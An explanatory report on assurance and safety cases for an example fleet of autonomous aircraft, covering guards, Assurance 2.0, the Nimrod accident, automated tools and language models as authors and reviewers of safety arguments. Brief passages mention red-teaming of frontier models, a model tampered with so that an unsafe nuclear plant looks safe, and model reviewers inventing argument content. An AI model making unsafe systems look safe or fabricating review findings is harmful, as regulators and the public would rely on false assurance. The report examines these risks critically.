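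The example fleet can tolerate one dangerous failure in 100,000 encounters. Suppose the main software fails in 1 encounter in 1,000 and the official puts the chance that the guard is imperfect at 1 in 100. The chance that both fail in an encounter is then at most:

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

This meets the target, and a weekly pipeline could now produce the evidence needed for the main software. Showing with 95% confidence that it fails in no more than 1 in 1,000 encounters takes about 3,000 simulated encounters without a failure. The 32-core machine would run these in about five minutes at the speed assumed earlier, though the simulator would still have to be realistic. The guard's proof remains valid as the main software changes each week, as long as the guard itself stays the same.

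The result averages two very different situations. With 99% probability the guard is perfect, and the fleet has no dangerous failures of this kind. With 1% probability it has a flaw, and in the worst case it never works. The fleet would then have a dangerous failure about every 100,000 hours, or four a year. Across both situations, the expected number of failures over 30 years is 1.2, the same as for unguarded software at the tolerated rate, but the chance of any failure falls from 70% to about 1%. However, all 200 aircraft carry the same guard, so they would all share any flaw.

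The 1 in 100 is also the hardest figure to justify. A proof does not establish it, because it includes the chance that the specification is wrong, a sensor gives the guard a false reading or the processor differs from its model. The rule that Littlewood and Strigini gave for judging a development method on its record would require 98 earlier guards, all perfect, for a 99% chance of success. Nobody is likely to have such a record, so the official has to rely largely on expert judgement.

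Uncertainty about the two figures can also be linked. Suppose both components rely on the same hazard analysis, and there is a 10% chance that it is poor. If it is good, the guard is perfect and the main software fails in 1 encounter in 1,800. If it is poor, the main software fails in 1 in 200 and the guard has a 10% chance of being flawed. The averages are still 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, but the chance that both fail can be as high as 1 in 20,000, five times the limit. Burns and Littlewood argue that the estimates can be independent when the evidence comes from different methods, for example when engineers measure one component's timing and calculate the other's. They assume that the deadlines are right. If a deadline is too late, two components that both meet it will fail together.

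### A guard for the example fleet

When a guard intervenes, it has to put the system into a safe state. For an aircraft in flight, that means a manoeuvre that leads out of danger. The proofs by Jeannin and colleagues for ACAS X suggest that a guard could compare each order from the main software with a set of orders proved safe for the aircraft's position and speed, and replace any order outside the set.

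This works only while there is still a safe manoeuvre the guard can order, so the guard has to act early enough for the fastest traffic it may meet. The manoeuvre must also be compatible with what the other aircraft does, since that aircraft may have its own guard.

A guard that intervenes too readily creates another danger, which the bound doesn't include because it covers only encounters in which both components fail. If the guard intervened needlessly once in 1,000 flight hours, the fleet would make 400 needless manoeuvres a year. Even if only 1 in 10,000 of them led to a dangerous failure, they would use up the entire tolerated rate.

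Sensing is often harder than logic. A guard that receives positions by radio can be simple, but even with a flawless proof it would miss every glider without a transponder. If it used a camera and a neural network to find gliders, it would depend on the kind of component it was meant to guard against. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this difficulty for self-driving cars and many other systems, and suggest several layers of guards. Guards that use some AI would themselves have simpler or different guards, ending with conventional components that engineers can fully assure. The operator could also fly only where every aircraft must carry a transponder. The guard's assumption that every aircraft transmits its position would then hold as long as other pilots obey the rule and their equipment works.

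The hazard must be simple enough to specify too. For the example fleet, the possibilities might look like this:

| Hazard | Rule for the guard | What it must sense | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision with an aircraft that has a transponder | Keep a minimum distance | The other aircraft's position and speed, by radio | Turn, climb or descend away |
| Collision with a glider that has none | Keep a minimum distance | The glider, by camera or radar | Turn, climb or descend away, if there is time |
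| Flying into a hillside | Keep a minimum height above the ground | The aircraft's own position, with a map | Climb |
| Running out of fuel | Keep enough to reach a landing site | Fuel, wind and distance | Fly to the nearest site |
| Emergency landing among people | No simple rule | People, vehicles and buildings below | None that is always safe |

A pilot whose engine fails looks for an empty field, and may change course after seeing children in it. Engineers could hardly write that judgement as a short rule and prove that a small program follows it. The operator could instead choose routes that always keep a prepared landing site within gliding distance. The guard would then need only a list of sites and a way to calculate whether the aircraft can reach one, and people could inspect the sites before takeoff.

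## Build the assurance case and look for its flaws

The pipeline's reports, the simulated encounters and the guard's proof each support a different claim. Somebody has to explain why, together, they show that the aircraft are safe enough to fly. That explanation is called an assurance case, or a safety case when it is about safety.

### Claim, argument, evidence and context

A claim is a statement that is true or false, such as "the guard never orders a descent below 150 metres". Evidence is something people can inspect, such as a proof or a test report. The argument explains why the evidence justifies the claim. Writers usually draw it as a tree, with the main claim at the top, smaller claims beneath it and evidence at the bottom. The context specifies which system the case covers and where and how people will use that system.

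Context matters because harm happens in a system's surroundings. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft. Likewise, a case for flying the example fleet over open sea would provide little support for flying it over a city.

Safety cases became established in Britain after a 1970s committee on workplace safety criticised detailed rules. Such rules encouraged people to comply without thinking and were often out of date by the time they took effect. Britain therefore made operators assess their own risks and justify their precautions, as the NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016) recount in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. Safety cases later spread to oil rigs, railways,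 military equipment, cars and some medical devices.

### A case built from pipeline evidence alone

Suppose the pipeline has just passed the fleet's 31st update. The operator asks the official to accept that, on its approved routes, the updated software will fail dangerously no more than once in 10 million flight hours. If the operator had only the pipeline's evidence, the case would consist of steps like these:

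| Evidence | Conclusion the operator draws | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The build is signed and its components match the list | The aircraft will run the code that the pipeline checked | Little, if the signing keys are secure and each aircraft confirms the installation |
| All tests passed | The code meets its specification | The inputs that nobody tested, and proof that the tests judge results correctly |
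| All tests passed | All hazards are controlled | Nearly everything |
| The scanner found no known weakness | An attacker cannot cause a collision | Weaknesses that are not yet in the catalogue |
| The AI reviewer raised no objection | The update is harmless | The reviewer's miss rate for dangerous faults |
| The last version flew for a week without a dangerous failure | The new version meets the target | About 30 million flight hours, and a reason to count the old version's hours |

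The third row is the easiest to accept by mistake, because "all tests passed" sounds like a statement about the whole system. To conclude from it that "all hazards are controlled", the operator would also have to show that the code behaves correctly on untested inputs, that the specification deals with every hazard on the operator's list, and that the list is complete. The pipeline provides no evidence for the last two.

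Writing out even this poor case helps the official see what to ask for. A hazard analysis would address the gap in the third row, but 1,000 more tests of the same kind would not.

### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed a stricter way to write these cases, called Assurance 2.0. In most assurance cases, the smaller claims only have to make the larger one likely. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) want the smaller claims to guarantee the larger one wherever possible, so that anyone who accepts all of them must accept the larger one too. The writers have to acknowledge any step that falls short of this.

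Suppose the operator argues that the fleet is safe because the software controls the risks from airliners, light aircraft and hillsides. The conclusion doesn't follow, because there may be a fourth hazard. The operator has to add a "side-claim" that these are all the hazards, and support it with evidence such as a thorough hazard analysis. A reviewer then has a specific statement to challenge.

Assurance 2.0 also separates what the evidence is from what it means. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) illustrates the difference with American bombers in the Second World War. Returning aircraft had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. These figures came only from aircraft that had survived, so they showed where an aircraft could be hit and still get home, not that the fuselage needed more armour. The statistician Abraham Wald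 therefore recommended putting the armour where there were no holes.

The step from measurement to meaning needs a "theory" that explains why, and under what conditions, that kind of evidence supports that kind of claim. The theory of statistical testing, for example, explains why 3,000 encounters without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000, provided that the test encounters match those in service. Bloomfield and Rushby want engineers to write such theories once, have experts approve them and reuse them in many assurance cases.

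They also ask how well the evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one. A measure that I. J. Good developed from wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing compares two probabilities:

weight of evidence = log [P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if it is false)]

An assurance case might claim that an update contains no dangerous fault and cite a clean review as evidence. If an AI reviewer catches 72% of dangerous faults and never objects to a good update, a good update is 1/0.28, or about 3.6, times as likely as a dangerous one to pass its review. For a static analyser that catches 5%, the ratio is only 1.05, so its clean report is very weak evidence for the claim.

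Finally, the writers and reviewers search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument. They write a short argument for or against each one. A separate team may also write a "countercase" to argue that the system is unsafe. The countercase needs only one strong defeater to succeed. The search ends when no credible new information would change the decision. This standard is demanding, and it depends on judgement because two experts may disagree about what is credible.

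### One branch of the example

With a guard in place, the fleet's main software is allowed to fail in at most 1 encounter in 1,000. In the first draft of this branch, the operator goes straight from a report that the software "passed 3,000 encounters" to the claim that it meets this limit with 95% confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby work through a similar example from statistical testing of nuclear systems, and their questions apply here.

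Bad software could have produced the same report if the testers carried on after failures. Software that failed in 1 encounter in 10 would reach 3,000 passes after about 3,300 attempts. The operator therefore rewrites the measured claim as "this version completed 3,000 successive encounters without failure, and had no other failures in testing". The operator then cites the theory of statistical testing and adds a side-claim that the theory's conditions hold.

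Reviewers then look for defeaters, and the operator records what happens to each:

| Doubt | What the investigation finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The tested program may differ from the one that will fly | The build records show identical files | Refuted, and kept on record for later reviewers |
| Engineers checked the oracle only against an older specification | It accepts near misses that the new specification forbids | Confirmed. Engineers correct the oracle and repeat the tests |
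| The simulator has no gliders without transponders | Some approved routes cross gliding areas | Confirmed. The operator keeps to airspace where transponders are compulsory |
| Another aircraft's transponder may fail | It happens, but rarely | Possibly acceptable, depending on how rarely |

If the requirements have changed since last year, an oracle's good results from last year are not evidence that it can judge the new ones, because it might have done just as well without that ability. This second doubt is easy to overlook because good past results sound like good evidence.

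Until somebody settles a doubt, the claim it concerns and every claim above that one in the tree count as unsupported. Those claims may still be true, since a safe aircraft can have a bad safety case, but the official has no grounds to authorise the update.

The fourth doubt will never disappear, so the operator has to estimate its size. The guard doesn't help, because it relies on the same radio signals as the main software. Across all causes, the fleet can tolerate a dangerous failure in 1 encounter in 100,000. If 1 encounter in 10,000 involved an aircraft with a broken transponder, and the software always failed to avoid it, this cause alone would produce ten times the tolerated rate. The operator would have to reduce that rate, for example by adding radar.

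If the figure were 1 in 10 million, it would use up only 1% of the allowance. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a doubt "minor" and warn that minor doubts can add up, so that ten might be acceptable but not 100. In this example, 100 doubts of that size would use up the whole allowance. The official therefore needs to keep a running total of the accepted doubts as well as judge each one.

### Nimrod XV230

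On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped during refuelling and ignited on a hot air pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser.

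*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official review led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, reported that the safety case was "riddled with errors" and had missed the key dangers. Those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so producing the case became a paperwork exercise with a conclusion settled in advance. BAE Systems left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and more than 30% "unclassified", and did not make this clear to the ministry. QinetiQ approved the work without properly checking it.

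The 30-year record was weaker evidence than it seemed. Engineers had added in-flight refuelling in the 1980s, so the early years of the record came from an aircraft without one of the features that contributed to the fire. An operator would make the same mistake by citing years of safe flying under earlier versions of the example fleet's software.

The open hazards were recorded doubts, so writing doubts down is not enough. Under Assurance 2.0, each would have left the main claim unsupported. But a project team convinced the aircraft is safe can mark a doubt as "negligible" without investigating it. The official should therefore pick some of the doubts the operator has dismissed and ask to see the evidence for dismissing them.

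Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases". He wanted them to be short, easy to understand and written by the people who run the system, as far as possible.

### Whether assurance cases make systems safer

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the method itself is flawed. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that confirmation bias will lead people asked to show that a system is safe to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. In hazard analysis, by contrast, engineers start by asking how the system could hurt someone. Leveson also saw little evidence that safety cases had improved safety.

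Supporters largely accept the danger of bias. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research showing that producing a safety case free of bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible. Bloomfield and Rushby count bias, along with complacency, among the main hazards of assurance. They reply that a case can use defeaters and countercases to include the search for danger that Leveson wants. That is a good answer in principle, but they acknowledge that recording defeaters systematically is new and needs further evaluation.

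Another defence is that the effort of writing a case makes engineers think. In the slides for *People struggle to produce good assurance cases* (2025), Bloomfield distinguishes people who produce good cases because they struggle from people who produce them despite struggling. If the first kind is common, an operator who buys a finished case from a consultant loses much of the benefit.

Standards that list objectives to meet, without requiring an explicit safety argument, also have a good record. Makers of airliner software have mostly followed such standards, namely DO-178C and its predecessors. The explicit argument made for the Nimrod's safety failed. But airliners also have experienced manufacturers, cautious designs and strict regulators, so the comparison does not show which approach works better. DO-178C would not have prevented the 737 MAX crashes, because their cause lay in the requirements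 and the hazard analysis behind them, both of which a good safety case has to justify.

There is little direct evidence on whether assurance cases work. *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017), a report for NASA by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, draws on a survey of more than 50 sources and interviews with nearly a dozen practitioners. It lists seven claimed benefits of assurance cases, with evidence for and against each. Much of that evidence was experience and expert opinion, which cannot show how many accidents the cases prevented.

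Accident statistics are unlikely to show soon whether safety cases reduce accidents. Suppose an industry had ten serious accidents in the decade before it adopted safety cases and five in the decade after. Even if safety cases made no difference, a fall at least that large would happen by chance about 15% of the time. Technology, training and traffic would also have changed.

On a smaller scale, the fleet's operator could plant faults in a copy of its own case, such as a test report from the wrong version, and see whether reviewers find them. The results would help the official judge how far to rely on a reviewer's approval, though they would not show that cases prevent accidents.

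### Putting a number on confidence

An official who has read a long case might want a single confidence figure, such as 93%. Graydon and Holloway examined 12 methods for calculating such a figure. Five used Bayesian networks, which combine probabilities along a diagram of causes and effects. Six used related theories that treat uncertainty separately from disbelief, and one used weighted averages. For most methods, the inventors had offered only an example in which the answer looked reasonable.

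Graydon and Holloway reproduced the inventors' examples where they could, then changed the inputs to see whether the results stayed plausible. For nine of the 12 methods, they found implausible results. They concluded that such methods need more validation before anyone uses them to decide whether a critical system may enter service.

Averaging confidence ratings can easily mislead. One of the 12 methods calculates confidence that a computation is correct as a weighted average of confidence in the specification and confidence in the proof. If an analyst rated the proof "very high" and the specification "very low", equal weights would give a result somewhere in the middle, even though the proof is only as useful as the specification.

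Bloomfield and Rushby's own first method had a different problem, as adding evidence could lower confidence in the main claim. It multiplied the confidence in all the pieces of evidence or, more cautiously, added up the doubts. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, found that six published cases contained 110 pieces of evidence on average. If an official were 99% confident in each of 110 pieces, multiplying would give 33% confidence in the main claim, and adding up the doubts would give none. Deleting half the evidence would raise the 33% to 58%, which is absurd unless that half was unnecessary.

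Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend this method for general use. Their replacement, described in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), takes account of why the case includes each smaller claim. If two smaller claims cover different circumstances, such as flights by day and by night, the case needs both. If they support the same conclusion in different ways, as a test and a proof do, the second can increase confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples do not affect the new method. They still put logic and the search for defeaters first, and use the numbers mainly to compare costs and find weak branches.

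Avoiding numbers can be dangerous, but so can relying on them. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, when decision-makers understood the phrase "fair chance" differently, and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, when managers relied on low numerical estimates of risk although engineers were seriously worried about the seals in cold weather.

Time is another obstacle. Diemert and Weber estimate that applying any one of three methods to a case of average size would take 13 to 26 hours, depending on the method. They assumed five minutes for each judgement about a piece of evidence, and real judgements may take much longer. Repeating the exercise for every weekly update would take the fleet's operator about 680 to 1,350 hours a year. An official would do better to spend that time on the weakest steps of the argument, and to use any overall figure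 only for rough comparisons between versions of the same case.

This advice applies to the disputed numbers, which measure how strongly someone believes the argument as a whole. It does not apply to numbers inside the case, such as 1 failure in 1,000 encounters, which are claims about the software that tests can support or refute.

### Safety cases for AI systems

A traditional safety case assumes that engineers wrote a specification, understand how the system works and control when it changes. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why modern AI models break these assumptions. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. There is often no agreed right answer to compare its output with. A supplier may also change the model without the operator's consent, so the operator cannot be sure the approved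 version is still in use.

Lee and colleagues offer templates for these situations, including one for arguing that the AI is no worse than whatever it replaces. This argument can work for the example fleet if the operator has good records of how often human pilots failed in similar encounters. It is much weaker if nobody ever assessed the old arrangement, which Lee and colleagues acknowledge is often the case. They demonstrate their approach on a system that helps a government evaluate tenders, where a mistake can be costly and unfair but is unlikely to kill anyone.

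The University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy has published a broader approach called the BIG ("balanced, integrated and grounded") argument. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World-first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI*, it covers the whole system, including the people and organisations around the AI. For the fleet, that would mean considering both the model's answers and the staff who maintain the aircraft and respond to alarms.

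Companies that develop the most advanced "frontier" models have also made safety cases part of their safety policies. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), from a British doctoral centre for safe AI, finds "significant limitations" in how AI alignment researchers have adapted methods from safety engineering. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, developers rely on random testing and on red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. These methods provide very low confidence, because no theory connects good test results with safe behaviour elsewhere. Developers of general-purpose models also cannot list the hazards, because they don't know where customers will use the models.

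*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to a frontier model, but offers hope only for useful comparisons of confidence between cases, not for a reliable absolute figure. It notes that practitioners have significant doubts about such figures. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) recommend modelling causes and effects in the system and its surroundings, which would help engineers judge whether the safety requirements are complete. They still expect some uncertainty to remain because the systems and their surroundings are so complex.

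If the fleet's operator wanted to replace its remote pilots with a frontier model, its safety case for the aircraft would need to include the developer's safety case for the model. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) found that frontier developers do not currently provide such cases. Without one, the operator would have to argue that the aircraft stays safe even when the model behaves badly, and the official should ask which component keeps it safe.

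## Decide how far software may write and update the assurance case

The example fleet's assurance case has to change every week, because each new version of the software needs new evidence. Updating a large case by hand is slow. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, mention that the safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Software can do part of the work, which consists of four different jobs:

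| Job | What it requires | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting evidence | A link from each claim to the right file, with its version and origin | The case cites a report on last month's software |
| Rebuilding the argument after a change | A record of which claims depend on which files | A claim looks valid because nobody linked it to the file that changed |
| Drafting a new argument | Knowledge of the system, its hazards and its surroundings | The draft reads well but leaves out a hazard |
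| Judging whether an argument is sound | The same knowledge, and the ability to recognise a bad argument that resembles a good one | A false step passes, or reviewers miss it among false alarms |

Ordinary software can collect evidence and rebuild arguments using fixed rules, and engineers can test whether it follows those rules. Drafting and judging arguments requires understanding the system, and most recent attempts to automate this work use large language models.

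### Keeping the case up to date

Wei, Foster and colleagues (2024) report in *ACCESS* that engineers still track most changes by hand, and that some keep no record of which claims depend on which documents. Their prototype tool links each claim to its supporting engineering files and, when a file changes, identifies the claims that may no longer hold. It can also run a theorem prover and use the result as evidence. They demonstrated the tool on an assurance case for an autonomous underwater vehicle.

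A dynamic assurance case also takes in data from the system in service. Suppose one claim about the fleet depends on the assumption that only 1 encounter in 10 million involves an aircraft with a broken transponder. The fleet has about 4,000 encounters a year, so it would then meet such an aircraft about once in 2,500 years. If ground radar revealed one in the first year, the software should mark the claim as unsupported until somebody investigated. A year without a sighting would be weak evidence for the assumed rate, because it would also be likely if the true rate were 1 in 10,000.

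### A tool that rebuilds an argument

Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, propose a framework that covers design, operation and later changes, but have so far built only the design part. Their example is a robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store and measures radiation. A guard between the robot's navigation software and its motors slows the robot when radiation passes one threshold and stops it at a higher one.

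The method relies on PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of events in a mathematical model. It works like this:

1. Engineers write a model of the robot and its guard. In the model, each move uses some battery charge and carries a small chance of entering a forbidden zone.
2. In a separate file, they list the properties to check, such as the probability that the robot ever enters a forbidden zone.
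3. When they save the properties file, a plugin called PRISM2GSN runs PRISM on the model and extracts the results from its output.
4. The plugin draws the argument as a tree. The main claim is that the model satisfies the whole set of properties. Below it is a smaller claim for each property, with the formula as context and PRISM's result as evidence.
5. Engineers open the tree in an editor and add labels by hand, for example to mark claims that still need evidence from service.

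Only a change to the properties file starts this process. If an engineer changes the model without saving the properties again, the old tree remains, with results from the old model. The fleet's operator would have the same problem if a tool updated the safety case when the test plan changed but not when the avoidance software did.

The formulas also need checking. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe one of them as a guarantee that warning-level radiation always puts the robot into its slower "caution" mode. As printed, the formula requires only that the warning and the slower mode are certain to occur together at some point. On a patrol with four warnings, a robot that entered caution mode only for the last would satisfy it. A second tool, RoboChart, checks the guard's response to every reading, but engineers have to link its results to the argument by hand. Of the 17 properties the paper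 lists for PRISM, 11 produce a number without setting a limit, so someone still has to decide which numbers are acceptable.

The case study showed that software can turn verification results into an argument without anyone copying figures by hand, which removes one source of mistakes. The robot was only an illustration, and the model of its guard was small, with 209 states in one of the checks. The study did not measure whether the tool saved time or helped reviewers find flaws.

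The planned later parts would reopen a claim when confidence in it fell below a threshold such as 0.95. The researchers are considering Bayesian networks and related theories to calculate that confidence, but Graydon and Holloway got implausible results from these kinds of methods.

### DARPA's ARCOS programme

The US military's research agency, DARPA, has funded a larger effort called Automated Rapid Certification of Software (ARCOS). Its goal, according to DARPA's *Automated Rapid Certification of Software*, is to automate the evaluation of evidence so that certifiers can "determine rapidly that system risk is acceptable". According to a talk recorded in HCSS's *Automated Rapid Certification of Software* (2019), relying on human evaluators to assess huge quantities of evidence leads to evaluations that are superficial, incomplete or extremely long.

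GE Aerospace, one of the contractors, reported in *GE Researchers Working to Speed Up Certification of Software* (2022) that recertifying even a modest code change could take a year and cost $5 million. At that rate, the example fleet's weekly updates would cost $260 million a year, and 52 of them would be awaiting approval at any time.

The programme set out to automate work on all four jobs. DOT&E's *ARCOS* (2022) lists tools to generate evidence for old and new software, store it with a record of its origin, construct assurance cases, and assess confidence in the arguments. DARPA also wanted a sound way to combine evaluations of separate components, so that certifiers would not have to re-evaluate a component for every system that uses it. This could save much work on an operating system or a radio. Combining evaluations is harder for collision avoidance, where two programs that are each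 safe alone can still conflict.

ARCOS has produced tools that others can try. Vanderbilt University's *ARCOS Tool Portal Now Open* announced a public website with simulators, verification tools and software for building assurance cases. The availability of these tools doesn't show that certifiers who use them decide as well as before. GE's figures describe the cost that ARCOS was meant to reduce, not a measured saving. A fair trial would give two groups of certifiers the same system with known flaws, let only one group use the tools, and compare the flaws each group found and the time each took.

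### Language models as authors

In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025) looked for evidence that language models can do this work. They found 14 publications on the subject. Seven proposed using models to write arguments and six proposed using them to suggest defeaters. Only eight of the 14 described a study of how well the method worked.

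Some of those studies did little more than test a model's factual recall. One group asked a model how many kinds of element an assurance diagram has, and the answer is in an online manual. Others checked whether a model could reproduce what people had written. In one, a model looked for defeaters to 58 statements in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, and human assessors judged that it had completely identified more than half of the known defeaters.

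Graydon and Lehman give two reasons to doubt such results. The examples came from papers published before the models' training ended, so a model may simply have repeated them. The examples were also small and academic, and left out much of what a real certification needs. Graydon and Lehman conclude that no study had shown that models can write full safety arguments in any field.

Models have improved greatly since these experiments, so the scores are out of date. The objections to the method still apply, because a stronger model may also have memorised more published examples. *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (2026) describes a more recent tool, which uses AI agents to generate cases for compliance with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. The fleet's operator could test such a tool fairly by comparing its draft with an unpublished case and counting the hazards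 that the draft omits.

Using a model to suggest defeaters is safer than using it to write the argument, because a useless suggestion wastes only a few minutes and a good one may reveal a hazard nobody had considered. The danger is that people may stop looking for defeaters themselves once the model has suggested some. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) calls the existing tools promising but limited in what they cover.

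Judging the suggestions is difficult too. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which two safety experts rated model-written defeaters and agreed very little. The paper proposes an automated scorer to avoid such subjective ratings. But if experts disagree about what makes a good defeater, there is no accepted standard for checking the scorer.

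### Language models as reviewers

Yu and colleagues tested four models from 2024 and early 2025 as judges of arguments, using four published assurance cases, including one for a patient-controlled pain relief pump. Each model reviewed every case against each of four criteria, with three kinds of instruction, and repeated each review five times, for a total of 960 reviews. Scores ranged from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (totally incorrect).

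All four models gave middling marks, with averages between 2.5 and 3.75. They agreed on individual ratings about as often as chance would produce (Fleiss' kappa ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, where 1 means complete agreement), though kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly all the marks fall in a narrow range, as they did here. An official could learn little from such a mark, since any of the cases might have received it.

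The written comments were more useful. In the pump's case, the model DeepSeek-R1 flagged that nothing supported the claim that the designers had dealt with overdoses, and it suggested suitable tests. But all the models' output sometimes included made-up content, such as parts of the argument that did not exist. They also failed when told to list all the duplicate labels in a case, which a few lines of ordinary code can do perfectly.

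Yu and colleagues could not calculate an error rate or the share of flaws the models found, because no public set of assurance cases comes with an agreed list of flaws. Instead, one of the researchers rated how coherent, useful and informative each review was. Their conclusion that models can assist human reviewers but not replace them therefore depends heavily on one person's ratings.

In a related task, *ARGOS* (2026) tested methods of generating dangerous scenarios for household robots and similar machines, and had a model and three human reviewers score the results. The model's scores were consistently about 1.5 points higher. It correctly identified the best method, but it also gave good marks to generic, repetitive scenarios that the people marked down and the researchers called "Correct Nonsense". In one example, about a robot delivering hot water, these scenarios mentioned the risk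 of slipping six times, while a better method revealed that an emergency stop could itself spill the water.

### Why a fluent argument can be harder to fault

A clumsy argument often shows where its writer was unsure. Suppose an engineer on the fleet's team writes, "Simulated traffic: used last year's records, mostly airliners. Gliders?" A reviewer would ask about gliders. A language model given the same records might write, "The simulated traffic reflects a full year of recorded operations." That sentence is accurate and reads better, but it leaves out the engineer's doubt about gliders.

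Language models produce plausible-sounding text whether or not the underlying argument is good, so *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) argues that government agencies must review AI output rigorously and design their procedures to ensure that this happens. In his 2025 slides, Bloomfield asked why he had preferred the "worse" safety report. He may have preferred it because its weaknesses were easier to see.

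People also tend to trust automated advice too much. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) summarises the main findings. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review found that both novices and experts overlook problems that a machine has not reported and follow its wrong advice, and that training alone does not prevent this. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. An AI reviewer that explains why an argument is sound could therefore make a human reviewer less careful.

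These studies did not test people reviewing AI-written safety cases. Graydon and Lehman point out that supervising a machine is a different task from writing an argument, and that nobody knows how well people do it. They also reject the reasoning that automation must be an improvement because people make mistakes. The hard part of an assurance case is the thinking, and a tool that saves only typing may not be worth the risk. Giving engineers a checklist of common defeaters might work just as well.

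Changing the order of review can reduce the problem. Human reviewers could write down their own doubts before they see the model's report, then use the report to look for anything they missed. They could also review a bare list of claims and evidence before reading the full text. Both steps take time, but they keep reviewers from starting with the model's assessment.

### AI-drafted documents for nuclear licensing

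The nuclear industry has begun to use AI for documents of this kind. A company that wants to build a reactor has to satisfy the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that the reactor will be safe. In the Argonne National Laboratory slides *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, Dave (2026) reports that licensing the NuScale reactor cost $500 million and took seven years. The aim is to cut this to $10 million and 18 months. Dave's team analysed more than 1,200 documents from applications for advanced reactors and found that requests for information and audits dominated the exchanges between the NRC and applicants.

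Most developers describe their tools as aids to drafting and searching. *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), a critical report from the US research organisation AI Now Institute, quotes several of them. Lloyd's Register and Microsoft plan to use past licensing data to draft documents "ready for review and refinement". Westinghouse offers a model trained on its own nuclear data for "AI-powered licensing support", and the company Atomic Canyon works with two national laboratories to "streamline licensing". ExecutiveGov reported that the Department of Energy, Idaho National Laboratory, Microsoft and the company Everstar have also generated licensing documents with AI and plan to compare such documents with NRC standards.

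AI Now mainly objects to treating licensing as paperwork. The documents are supposed to record that the people responsible for a reactor understand its risks and control them. If a model writes the hazard analysis, the company may have a good document that nobody there can explain. This objection applies however accurate the model is. The Nimrod's safety case shows that people can also produce a safety document without understanding the risks.

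The AI Now Institute also warns that small mistakes in convincing text could contribute to a catastrophe. It cites tests in which leading models correctly answered fewer than half of a set of short factual questions. Those models date from 2024, and current ones are much better. But even if only 1 statement in 1,000 were wrong, an application with 20,000 statements would contain about 20 errors.

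The developers say engineers review and correct the drafts. AI Now Institute replies that reviewers tend to trust a machine's output, and that checking it properly could take longer than writing the document. It supports the second point with an experiment in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower. That experiment used tools from early 2025 and a different kind of work, so it is weak evidence about licensing now. The evidence of over-reliance is stronger because it covers many kinds of automation. The planned comparison with NRC standards could show whether the documents are adequate, but not whether the applicant's engineers understand them.

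There are also security objections. An attacker might tamper with a model so that it makes an unsafe plant look safe. A developer that trains a model on detailed reactor designs also gives the AI company sensitive nuclear knowledge. AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* calls for a federal ban on generative AI in nuclear permitting. Such a ban would prevent AI-written safety arguments, but it could also prevent an engineer from using a model to find an old report on a faulty valve, a much less risky use whose result is easy to check.

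The NRC is expanding its own use of AI. An NRC presentation sets out plans for 2026 that cover licensing, inspections and acceptance reviews, which check whether an application is complete enough to examine. The plans also include trying out AI agents. In June the NRC's deputy chief AI officer, Basia Sall, said that AI was already shortening reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). Applicants still have to provide "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" of the public, whichever tools they use to write the application.

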